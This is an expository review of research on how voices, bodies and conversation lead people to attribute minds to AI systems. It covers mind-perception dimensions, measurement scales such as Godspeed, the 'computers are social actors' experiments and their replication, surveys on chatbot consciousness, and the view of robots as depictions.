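# Talking and embodied AI: how voices and bodies affect the minds people see in machines and their relations with other people

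## What it means to see a mind in a machine, and how researchers measure it

Mind perception is the judgement that something has mental capacities, such as the ability to plan, remember or feel pain. People make this judgement about one another, infants, animals, computers and robots. They can see a mind where there is none or miss one that is there. Psychologists use a broader term, anthropomorphism, for attributing any humanlike trait, mental or otherwise, to something that is not human. The subject now has practical importance because people talk with AI systems aloud and meet them in robots, as well as typing to them. Researchers want to know whether a voice or a body leads people to attribute more understanding or feeling to an AI than text does, and whether that judgement is justified. They also study how talking with machines affects the way people treat each other.

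A user might ask an AI, "My sister has stopped answering my calls. What should I say to her?" She could type the question into a chat window and read the answer, ask her phone and hear the answer in a warm, unhurried voice, or ask a small robot on the kitchen table that turns its head towards her before it replies. The same language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) could give the same answer, word for word, in all three cases. Speech adds paralinguistic cues (features such as pitch, pace, loudness and pauses), and the robot adds a body that moves and takes up space. Neither improves the advice, but both may make the user more confident that something understood her.

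All of these channels exist in late 2026. AI companies offer live speech modes that let users talk with a model and interrupt it. Smart speakers put an assistant in a device on a shelf, and several firms sell wearable devices and tabletop robots meant mainly for companionship. Robots that act on ordinary language are newer. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a type of system that turns camera images and worded instructions into movements. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists dexterity, reliability and learning speed among the goals for the model, which have more to do with handling objects than with conversation.

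Few people have much experience of social robots. Among survey respondents who had dealt with an AI agent they considered socially intelligent, 97.2% named a chatbot and 2.8% a physical robot, according to *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026). So participants in most robot experiments are meeting something unfamiliar.

### Agency and experience

The standard account of mind perception comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. They judged which of the two was more capable of, for example, feeling pain. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities. The researchers then looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together. If the characters that scored high on fear also scored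 high on hunger, the two capacities probably belonged to one underlying dimension.

They found two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, and covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and act, and covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God, for instance, scored high on agency and low on experience. The two dimensions also related differently to moral judgments. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. How much people thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency but only 0.22 with its experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and 0.26 with its agency.

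The finding has held up well enough to organise the field, but it is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. The first dimension alone accounted for 88% of the variation and the second for 8%, so across these 13 characters the capacities mostly rose and fell together. Consciousness, described in the survey as "having experiences and being aware of things", belonged to both dimensions. In the supplement, Gray and colleagues report its loading (roughly, its correlation with a dimension) as 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Respondents also judged the robot, Kismet, only from a picture and a short caption that referred to it as "his".

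Later researchers have divided the mind differently. Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, describe two rival schemes with three dimensions each. The first consists of bodily sensations, social and emotional abilities, and perception and thought. The second keeps feeling as a single dimension and splits agency into basic abilities, such as moving and remembering, and social and moral ones, such as telling right from wrong. The choice of scheme affects what a study can detect, since a voice might raise people's ratings of one part of agency but not the other.

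For the user with the silent sister, four everyday attributions matter more than the dimensions. She might think the AI understood her, meaning it grasped what her words meant and what the quarrel was about. She might think it intelligent because its advice was good. She might think it intended something, such as to help her. Or she might think it conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Making one of these attributions doesn't commit her to the others, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats whether such attributions are warranted as a separate question for each capacity.

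People attribute some mental capacities to machines and not others. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults how far language models possess 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that defined subjective experience as "the ability to experience the world from a single point ...". The median American put the chance that AI systems then had it at 5%, and the median AI researcher at 1%. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but most of the researchers did not. Someone who shares the public's view and then gets good counsel from an AI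 therefore has a reason to reconsider whether it has subjective experience.

### Voice, face, body and place

Researchers call the channel of an interaction, such as typed text or speech, its modality. Physical embodiment means having a material body, which robots have and chatbots and animated characters lack. Co-presence means being in the same physical place as the user, so a robot on a video call has a body but is not co-present.

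| Set-up | Voice | Visible face or figure | Material body | In the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | no | no | no | no |
| Phone voice | yes | no | no | no |
| Smart speaker | yes | no | a casing only | yes |
| Animated character on a screen | usually | yes | no | no |
| Robot on live video | usually | yes | yes | no |
| Robot at the table | usually | yes | yes | yes |

The top and bottom rows differ in every respect, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To separate the effect of having a body from the effect of being in the room, Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and compared robots in the room, robots on a screen and virtual characters.

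Studies use the same terms in different ways, which can mislead readers who compare them. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) list six notions of embodiment. The loosest requires only that a system and its surroundings can disturb each other, so it includes bacteria. They also use "copresence" for virtual agents and reserve "colocation" for robots. Other researchers use "co-presence" for a feeling of not being alone. That feeling is closer to social presence, the user's sense of being with another social being. A person may have this sense with a voice on the phone but not with a robot a metre away.

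### The measures

In mind ratings, the most direct method, people score a machine on each of a list of mental capacities. The results depend heavily on how researchers combine the scores. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, used two items on whether their chatbot could think and act and two on whether it could feel pain and fear. They combined all four into one scale, on which the average score was 2.9 out of 7. On such a scale, a chatbot rated high on thinking and low on feeling could get the same score as one rated in the middle on both.

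Rating a thing's capacities also differs from saying that it has a mind. Koban and Banks pooled six studies of one humanoid robot, in which 967 participants rated its capacities and then answered yes or no to whether it had "a mind". Ratings of its feelings correlated moderately with answering yes, but ratings of its social and moral abilities did not reliably predict the answer. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that a person can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it, so even a yes is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore separate explicit attribution (what people say when asked) from implicit attribution (what their behaviour or brain activity suggests).

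The best-known instrument in robotics is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) assembled in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* so that engineers would stop improvising their own. Respondents rate a robot on 24 pairs of opposed words, with five points per pair, grouped into the five scales named in the title. The perceived intelligence scale includes incompetent/competent and ignorant/knowledgeable. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly.

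A robot's anthropomorphism score on that last list can rise even if people don't think it is any more conscious. Suppose a participant gives a robot 2 on the first four pairs and 1 on movement, for an average of 1.8. If engineers make the robot move more smoothly and she changes only her movement rating, to 5, the average rises to 2.6. The movement item also makes little sense for a voice on a phone, so the scale is better for comparing robots with each other than for comparing a robot with a chatbot.

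Bartneck and colleagues mainly checked whether the items within each scale were consistent with each other, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, for which the usual minimum is 0.7. The anthropomorphism scale scored between 0.86 and 0.93. This shows that its items are consistent, but not what they measure. They advise using the scores to compare robots, never as absolute values, and they expected answers to shift as people got used to robots. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue that grades such instruments, gives the Godspeed scale 23% for the quality of its development in its entry *Godspeed scale* (2024). The database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2025) gives the mind survey 69%, though with no reported reliability.

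Researchers have questionnaires specifically for social presence. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, had 240 students get to know a stranger for five minutes face to face, by instant messaging or by video call. Their 36 items cover, among other things, noticing the partner, paying attention and understanding each other's feelings. Scores for meeting in person differed from scores for the other two on four of the questionnaire's six parts. Text and video did not differ in the way theory predicted, and students who typed scored higher on emotional understanding than those on video (4.82 against 4.42 on a seven-point scale). The measure may not be sensitive enough, or typing to someone may feel as close as seeing them. Either would be a problem for later studies that use such scales to compare a chatbot with a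 voice, especially since Harms and Biocca tested people talking with people. Sterna and Zibrek (2021) add that researchers still disagree about whether social presence is mostly a mental state to ask about or behaviour to observe.

Observing behavior avoids some of these problems. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* reports an experiment in which participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. The tasks tested greeting, cooperation, trust and personal space. Participants readily greeted the robot in both conditions, but they may have believed someone was there or only returned a wave out of habit. Bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance are also ambiguous because, as Bartneck and colleagues note, they show arousal but don't distinguish anger from joy.

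Brain imaging shows whether regions that are active when people think about other people's thoughts are also active when they deal with a machine. Those regions do other work as well, so activity in them suggests but doesn't establish what the person believes. Many of these studies are also about being in the same room as a robot, but a participant in a scanner usually sees it on a screen.

### Reading the numbers

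An effect size expresses how large a difference is, in units that allow comparison between studies. For two groups the usual one is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In Harms and Biocca's study, students who met in person averaged 5.11 on noticing their partner and being noticed, and the others averaged 4.51. The standard deviation was just under 0.8, so d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is about 0.76. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 78 in 100 of the students who met in person would score above the average of those who did not.

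A 95% confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated from those studies would contain the true value. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a five-minute video presenting language models as companions. Those participants gave an average rating of 2.76 across all 40 capacities (95% interval 2.61 to 2.91), compared with 2.40 (2.32 to 2.49) for everyone else. The intervals don't overlap, so chance in how participants were assigned to groups is unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference is only about a third of a point, and both averages were in the lower half of the scale.

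Researchers also report p, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as theirs if there were no real difference. By custom, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A higher p does not prove that there is no effect. Lee and Hahn, with 137 participants, calculated that their more complex analyses had a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they would miss such an effect about one time in three.

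None of these figures can correct a confounded comparison, in which two things change together and either could explain the result. If people credit a talking robot with more mind than a typed chatbot, the cause could be the voice, the face, the body, its presence in the room or its novelty. Assigning participants at random doesn't solve this, because it balances the people in the two groups but doesn't separate the machine's features. Experimenters need to change one thing at a time, for instance by showing the same robot in the room and on live video, though even then the screen makes it smaller and flatter. Speech is also hard to isolate because people word things differently aloud than in writing, and a language model that composes its own replies will answer them differently. Experimenters can hold the words constant with a script, as Lee and Hahn did, but then the user can't steer the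 conversation freely.

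## The view that a voice or a body is itself a cue to mind

For most of human history, only people talked. On one widely held view, people still react to a voice or a humanlike body as they would to a person, even when it belongs to a machine. The voice or body is a social cue, a feature that people take as a sign of another social being, regardless of how the machine works inside. On this view, people will see more mind in a machine that has more of these cues. Researchers in communication, psychology and robotics have each developed a version of this view, and they disagree about how much each extra cue adds.

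### Computers as social actors

The oldest version of this view comes from Reeves and Nass (1996), two communication researchers at Stanford. In *The Media Equation*, they drew on 35 studies to argue that people treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places. Researchers call the part about computers "computers are social actors", or CASA.

They took an established finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the original experiment again. For example, people like those who praise them, even when they don't deserve the praise. The corresponding prediction is that users will like a computer that flatters them, and a computer tutor replaces the human tutor in the experiment.

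The best-known example concerns politeness. People give kinder, less varied answers to someone who asks about his own performance than to a third party who asks the same question. Reeves and Nass had 22 people, all daily computer users, study with a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, tested the participants on them and then praised its own teaching. Half the participants rated the session on that computer and half on another one across the room. Those who stayed at the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. Afterwards they all said they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer.

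Reeves and Nass took the denials as a sign that the politeness was unconscious. Human brains evolved in a world where only humans behaved in rich social ways, so it was safe to follow the rule "When in doubt, treat it as human". They also considered whether participants were being polite to the programmer. Nobody reported thinking about the programmer, and those who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness to the programmer would not have made them franker on the second.

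Experiments on other social rules found similar effects. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of online health programmes, people cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team than with one on the opposing team. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, describe an experiment in which people thought a computer knew more about love and relationships if it had a female voice, and more about technical subjects if it had a male voice.

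None of this shows that people believe a computer has a mind. Reeves and Nass wrote that anthropomorphism is rare and does not cause these responses. In 2000, Nass and Moon also rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation, and argued that people apply social rules mindlessly, following familiar scripts without asking whether they fit. The experiments are evidence about perceived mind only if the behaviour counts as implicitly attributing a mind to the computer, which is how Lee and Hahn interpret it. Their interpretation is open to dispute, because someone can be polite to a machine out of habit without attributing anything to it.

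When Reeves and Nass repeated the politeness experiment with human speech from a small speaker, the results matched those for text, and they concluded that voices made the interaction no more social. Their account therefore implies that people respond socially to a machine once it has what Nass and Moon called "enough cues", which a few lines of text can provide, and that further cues don't strengthen the response.

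Lombard and Xu proposed the graded version, in which people respond more socially to machines with more cues and to machines whose cues are more humanlike. They think the quality of the cues matters more than the number. Their main examples of primary cues, each enough to make a machine seem like a social being, are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. They class language as a secondary cue, too weak to have this effect by itself. That is hard to reconcile with people's politeness to a text-only computer, unless they were reacting to its responsiveness, which Lombard and Xu count as sufficient. Treating language as a weak cue also looks less plausible now that so many people have typed to a fluent chatbot. Lombard and Xu mention one result that doesn't fit the idea that more cues bring a more social response. Adding cartoon characters to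 a computer made it more likeable and trustworthy but did not make its flattery work better.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) tried to explain why people anthropomorphise some things more than others. Their theory has three factors, and cues such as voices and bodies mainly affect one of them.

That factor is knowledge about humans. People know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they interpret an unfamiliar thing in human terms until they have a better model of it. Waytz describes the factor in *Making meaning by seeing human* as how accessible and active the concept "human" is in someone's mind. A voice or a face would make that concept come to mind more readily.

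People also want to understand and predict what is around them, a desire psychologists call effectance motivation. If a machine behaves in a puzzling way, thinking "it's annoyed with me" gives the user at least some explanation. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies in which people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable. This complicates comparisons between robots and chatbots, since people might see more mind in a robot only because they can't tell what it will do next.

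The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the wish for company. Lonely people have more reason to seek connection and may see a machine as someone to connect with.

All three factors could apply to the user whose sister has stopped answering her calls. The assistant's voice makes her think of a person, she doesn't know how it arrives at its advice, and she misses her sister. Her neighbour, who builds language models and lives with several other people, might hear the same voice and attribute much less to it. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) relates two motives, the wish for company and the wish to predict, to the two dimensions of mind perception, experience and agency. If each wish affects a different dimension, a lonely user and a puzzled one could attribute different capacities to the same assistant.

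Unlike CASA, this theory is directly about perceived mind. It also implies that people will see less of a mind in a machine as they learn how it works, whereas Reeves and Nass thought even experts would keep responding to it socially.

### A body in the room

Most social robots don't need a body for their work. An app could remind someone to take her tablets, for example. Deng and colleagues therefore ask when a body is worth the expense, and discuss the "embodiment hypothesis", which holds that a physical body has "a measurable effect on performance and perception of social interactions". A body gives a machine more ways to communicate, such as moving closer or backing away, looking at the person speaking, and pointing. Engineers designed robot hands to grip things, but fingers that move separately also let a robot gesture. Researchers usually predict that people will find a robot in the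 room more engaging than a character on a screen.

Philosophers use similar language for a different claim. The thesis of embodied cognition is that an agent's thinking depends on its body beyond the brain, including how it senses and moves. This thesis is about the agent itself, while the robotics hypothesis is about the person watching, so either could be true without the other. For example, people might find a robot captivating even if it had no thoughts.

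*User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) compared how people responded to a robot seen live and through different displays. A hidden technician operated a child-sized robot called Roboy while it talked with an actor about his calendar and shopping for about four and a half minutes. The 119 participants whose data the researchers analysed watched the scene live, in a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. As the researchers had expected, the type of presentation affected how immediate the scene felt. Results for how humanlike the robot seemed were mixed, and the type of presentation had no effect on how likeable or eerie it seemed or on whether people wanted to buy one.

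These results give the hypothesis only modest support. The questions about immediacy included whether Roboy felt "within my grasp", which has more to do with distance than with mind. Participants also watched someone else talk to the robot, so they never experienced it looking at or answering them. And with about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium-to-large differences.

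### Why speech might be special

Many people think as they speak. They slow down while searching for a word, speed up when they are sure of themselves, and change pitch when something surprises them. A listener therefore hears signs of the thinking behind the words. A writer may hesitate just as much, but the finished text doesn't show it.

In *The sound of intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) predicted that a person's speech would reveal a capacity for thought. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, Schroeder suggested that natural variation in the voice, such as in tone, may convey thoughtfulness. Experiments comparing heard and written words have given the idea some support.

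If the argument is right, variation in a voice matters more than the sound itself. A flat synthetic voice should add little to the mind people see in a machine, and an expressive one should add more. The research that Lombard and Xu review fits this prediction. Human-sounding voices generally produced stronger social responses than machine-sounding ones, and language with fillers such as "uh" generally strengthened responses too. But a pause in a machine's speech need not correspond to any thinking. Designers can insert one, or a speech model can reproduce the pauses in its training recordings, and listeners may still respond to it.

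The argument is also compatible with Reeves and Nass's finding that a voice was no more social than text. They measured whether people followed a rule of politeness, and text alone may have been enough to make people follow it. A voice could still affect how intelligent or thoughtful the computer seemed.

### What the accounts predict

Suppose the user with the silent sister gets the same advice as text, from a voice on a phone, from an animated character and from a robot on her table. If people need only enough cues to cross a threshold, fluent text may already be enough, and she should treat all four alike. If cues add up, she should see more mind in the phone voice than in the text, and more still in a character with both a voice and a face. The robot could rank even higher. But an animated character can have all the main cues that Lombard and Xu call primary, so if the robot looks and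 sounds the same, any further advantage must come from its material body or its presence in the room. The argument about speech supports a narrower prediction, that an expressive voice with no face could suggest more thought than a face with text captions.

Typed chat can also have many social cues. Lee and Hahn gave their chatbot a human name and picture, had it refer to itself as "I", and showed three moving dots for one to six seconds before each message. Users still gave it a low mind rating on average. The study had no plain version for comparison, so the cues may have had some effect, but they clearly didn't persuade most users that the chatbot had a mind. When a study compares "text" with "voice", the results will depend on which kind of text it uses.

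### The politeness experiment, thirty years on

If social responses to computers come from slow evolution, a few decades of living with computers should not change them. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the politeness experiment that Nass and his colleagues published in 1994, which had ten students per condition. She used their script and procedure, in which a computer presented 20 facts and praised itself. Of her 132 participants, 74 rated the session on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

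In 1994 the average ratings were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, while Heyselaar's participants averaged 5.7 on both. Her ratings also varied by about the same amount in the two conditions, whereas the original ratings varied less on the same computer. The 1994 difference was very large, with a Cohen's d of about 1.6. Heyselaar's was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from her group sizes, of roughly −0.37 to 0.31. Her study could have missed a small politeness effect, but not one close to the original in size.

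Heyselaar notes that she couldn't get the original model of computer and that she tested only politeness, one of many social rules in the CASA research. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected, and so been polite on both. The averages are consistent with that. If people had simply stopped being polite, one might expect the rating on the same computer to fall towards 4.5, but the rating on the other computer rose. This is only a hint, because comparing raw averages between different students thirty years apart is risky. The original study also had a group that answered on paper, which would have helped to settle the question, but Heyselaar left it out because paper and screen differ in other ways.

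Her own explanation is novelty. Computer users in the early 1990s mostly wrote documents and email, so a machine that taught them and praised itself was new. She points out that studies found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This is weak evidence because she didn't measure novelty and sorted the studies after their results were known. It also isn't obvious that a chatbot was old technology in 2003.

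The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* offers some support. It reports that the effect persists in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but is absent in adults aged 18 to 29, and it attributes the difference to familiarity. The difference could also arise if people become more courteous in questionnaires as they get older.

Defenders of CASA can accept the novelty explanation only if they give up the claim that the response is automatic for everyone. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the theory in which people, with experience, develop separate scripts for dealing with machines and stop borrowing the ones they use with people. This is close to the three-factor theory, in which people gradually replace their model of a human with a better model of the machine. The original account is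 still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "a useful theoretical anchor" for work on politeness towards machines.

Other researchers object that people don't treat machines and humans equally. In the experiments in *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. Lombard and Xu's reply to such findings is that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently, and all of those responses are social. This protects the theory but makes it difficult to say what behaviour would count against it. The graded version is easier to test, since it requires only that people respond more to a machine with more cues than to one with fewer.

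Heyselaar expects chatbots and robots to lose their effect as they become ordinary. *One size fits all?* suggests that robots may no longer be new, since some care homes and households already use them. But robots are probably still new to most people, since so few of those who have dealt with a socially intelligent machine say it was a robot.

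## The views that conversation matters more than form, and that users play along

Typed chat poses a problem for the view that a voice or a body is itself a cue to mind. It has no face, gaze or voice, yet some people come away from a conversation suspecting that the machine has a mind. Two rival views might explain why. One is that people judge a machine by what it says and does, so a voice or a body matters only if it changes the exchange. The other is that people treat talking machines much as they treat puppets, playing along with a character while knowing that a machine produces it.

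### Attribution from conversation alone

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published an essay suggesting that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, may be conscious. Koplin and Moss discuss the essay in *Is AI Conscious?* (ScienceAlert, 2026). Dawkins wasn't certain, but he found Claude's abilities hard to explain without some kind of inner experience. He called Claude "she" and wrote that he keeps any doubts about her consciousness to himself, "for fear of hurting her feelings". Unlike the students in Reeves and Nass's politeness experiment, who denied being polite to a computer, Dawkins knew he was being polite and did so because Claude might have feelings.

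Koplin and Moss mention two earlier cases. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had interests and that people should use it only with its consent. In the 1960s users confided in ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules for asking them about their experiences and beliefs. ELIZA had almost none of the abilities that impressed Dawkins, so ability can't be the whole explanation. But ELIZA did respond to what the user had just typed. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review in which people most reliably attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that produce language and respond to what the user does, as typed chatbots do.

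In 2024 the psychologists Colombatto and Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents, who rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% thought it possible that ChatGPT has such experience. People who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. In a University of Waterloo statement, Colombatto said the results "demonstrate the power of language", since ChatGPT looks and works so differently from a person.

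The 67% is easy to over-read because it combines people who thought consciousness barely possible with people who were nearly sure of it. The low median estimate in Dreksler and colleagues' survey is consistent with most people not believing in it but being unwilling to rule it out. Later figures vary with the question. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a representative survey in which about 20% of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists, and notes that people still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things. Koplin and Moss cite a figure that roughly one in three chatbot users have thought their chatbot might be conscious, which is a weaker condition than believing that it is.

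*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below human adults. They rated it below everything except robots on experience. A machine clearly doesn't need a body for people to credit it with thought. The comparison with robots is weaker evidence than it seems, because many respondents may have pictured a robot that doesn't talk.

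### What exposure does

Heavy users of ChatGPT might see more mind in it because they have talked with it more, or they might talk with it more because they already saw a mind in it. An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling who sees the chatbot. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments using models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. According to *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), a column originally written for Psychology Today, participants either read short samples of a chatbot's replies or chatted with one live, and rated its agency and experience. Even brief exposure raised ratings of agency and, in some cases, of experience.

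Reading samples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. According to the column, this was because many participants asked the live chatbot plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, while the samples displayed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. If so, what the chatbot said mattered more than whether participants chatted with it, and the size of the effect depends on who picks the samples.

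Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, looked for the features of a reply that make the difference. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a point of view. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one, also from 1 to 5. For every participant the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

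rating = a + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × emotionality + … + b₈ × knowledge

Each b is the change in that person's rating when one feature rises by a point and the others stay the same. If someone's b for self-reflection were 0.4, she would rate a passage with the top score on that feature 1.6 points higher than one with the bottom score.

The equations had statistically significant predictive power for 82 of the 123 participants. Among those 82, self-reflection significantly affected the ratings of 39 people and emotionality those of 35, mostly raising them. Knowledge significantly affected the ratings of 39 and mostly lowered them. So when the user asks about her silent sister, a reply listing five well-researched steps towards reconciliation may seem less conscious than one in which the AI questions whether it has understood the quarrel. Dawkins, by contrast, reasoned that impressive abilities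 pointed towards consciousness.

Part of the result is nearly circular. The researchers defined self-reflection as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on one's internal states, so participants were more or less judging whether an AI that describes an inner life sounds as if it has one. Participants may also have rated how conscious the passage sounded without believing anything about Claude. The finding about knowledge is more interesting because it avoids the circularity.

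People also differed a great deal. Kang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups, and fluent writing lowered the ratings in one group and raised them in another. *AI models as consciousness attributors* highlights this reversal when discussing the study. An experiment that reports only the average effect of a cue could find no effect even if the cue changed many participants' ratings, raising some and lowering others.

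Participants who knew more about language models thought it more likely that the AI was conscious (a correlation of 0.34), and so did those who used chatbots more often (0.31). Jacobs and colleagues also found more attribution among people with more previous exposure. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's three-factor theory implies the opposite. The theory could still be right if the people who score high on such questions are enthusiasts rather than experts, and the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues did give a lower estimate than the public. Another part of the theory, on loneliness, has better support. In his thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs reports that loneliness predicted how much experience, but not how much agency, people attributed to language models, and that the link with experience depended on their previous exposure.

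One recent simulation suggests that whether a user sees a mind in an AI depends more on the user than on what the AI says about itself. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play both user and assistant in thousands of conversations. Instructions to flatter the user and put her comfort first made the assistant speak of itself as having a mind far more often, yet the simulated users attributed no more mind to it. Giving the user an anxious attachment style raised by 13.4 percentage points the share of her messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. No people took part, and the attachment effect ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user, so this is a hypothesis to test with people. Experiments could also check whether an AI's talk about its own feelings persuades people during a conversation, as it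 seems to persuade people rating passages.

### Behaviour rather than material

The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke's idea of functional embodiment extends similar reasoning beyond language, treating a system's behaviour as more important than its material form. Suppose an animated character looks up when the user speaks, follows her glance towards the phone and waits when she hesitates, whereas a robot on the table sits still and plays back its advice. The character has no material body, but it behaves more like something that shares her situation than the robot does.

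*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes a hospital experiment that gives this some support. Children aged 3 to 10 chatted, sang and played with a bear-like robot called Huggable, which a specialist in child care operated out of sight. Some met the moving robot, some saw a moving version on video and some had the same robot motionless. The children's language expressed more joy and less sadness with either moving version than with the motionless robot, so movement had an effect that a physical body alone did not. However, the researchers measured the children's feelings, and a child can enjoy a moving bear without thinking that it has a mind.

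People who hold this view can accept that robots often make a stronger impression than chatbots. They would explain this by saying that a body lets a machine do more, such as point, hand over a cup or move out of the way. They would not expect two systems that behave identically to make different impressions only because they are made of different things.

### Machines as depictions

Clark, a psychologist of language, and Fischer, who studies how people interact with robots, ask why people chat with robots, show them things and feel sorry for them while knowing that they are metal and plastic, which seems irrational. They answer that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, meaning a physical thing that represents someone by looking, sounding or feeling like them. Statues and films are depictions too, but nobody can hold a conversation with a statue. Robots are most like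 dolls, hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. Clark and Fischer also include Siri and Alexa, so the account covers voices that have no body.

A depiction has three layers: a physical base, the features of that base that represent something, and the character they represent. In Michelangelo's *David*, the base is a tall piece of Carrara marble. The features that represent something include the marble's shape but not its size, surface damage or pigeon droppings. The character is the biblical David, about to fight Goliath. In the robot on the kitchen table, the base is plastic, motors, a loudspeaker and a battery. The features that represent something include the round head, the way it turns and the voice, but not the charging cable. The character is whoever the user imagines from these features, perhaps a kind and patient listener. Parts of the layers correspond. For example, a camera lens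 in the base represents an eye, and the character sees with that eye.

People can attend to any of the layers and switch quickly between them. Clark and Fischer describe a serving robot called Smooth that offered water to three Danish adults. When the robot said "Cheers!", one of the three, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, raised her glass and answered "Cheers", though the robot had no arms to raise a glass. A moment later she spoke to her companions in Danish while still smiling at the robot, which had spoken only English. That would have been rude in front of a person. One of the men never joined in, and walked round the back of the robot to see what it was carrying.

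Playing along requires what Clark and Fischer call engagement and appreciation. A theatre audience is engaged when it feels horror as Hamlet stabs Polonius, but it also appreciates that the stabbing is a depiction, so nobody calls an ambulance. People who watched a video of someone choking and hitting a toy dinosaur called Pleo reported more pity than people who watched it being stroked. On this account, they pitied the dinosaur character, not the machinery. Similarly, a user can be comforted by a robot's patience and still remember that it is a machine that needs charging.

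A depiction also needs a framework for interpreting it, such as the label beside a statue. Designers supply one when they introduce a robot as a tutor or a companion. The account could therefore explain why Chen and colleagues' short video about language models as companions raised people's ratings, since viewers learned from it which character to look for. But when Stone varied whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms, the wording made no difference.

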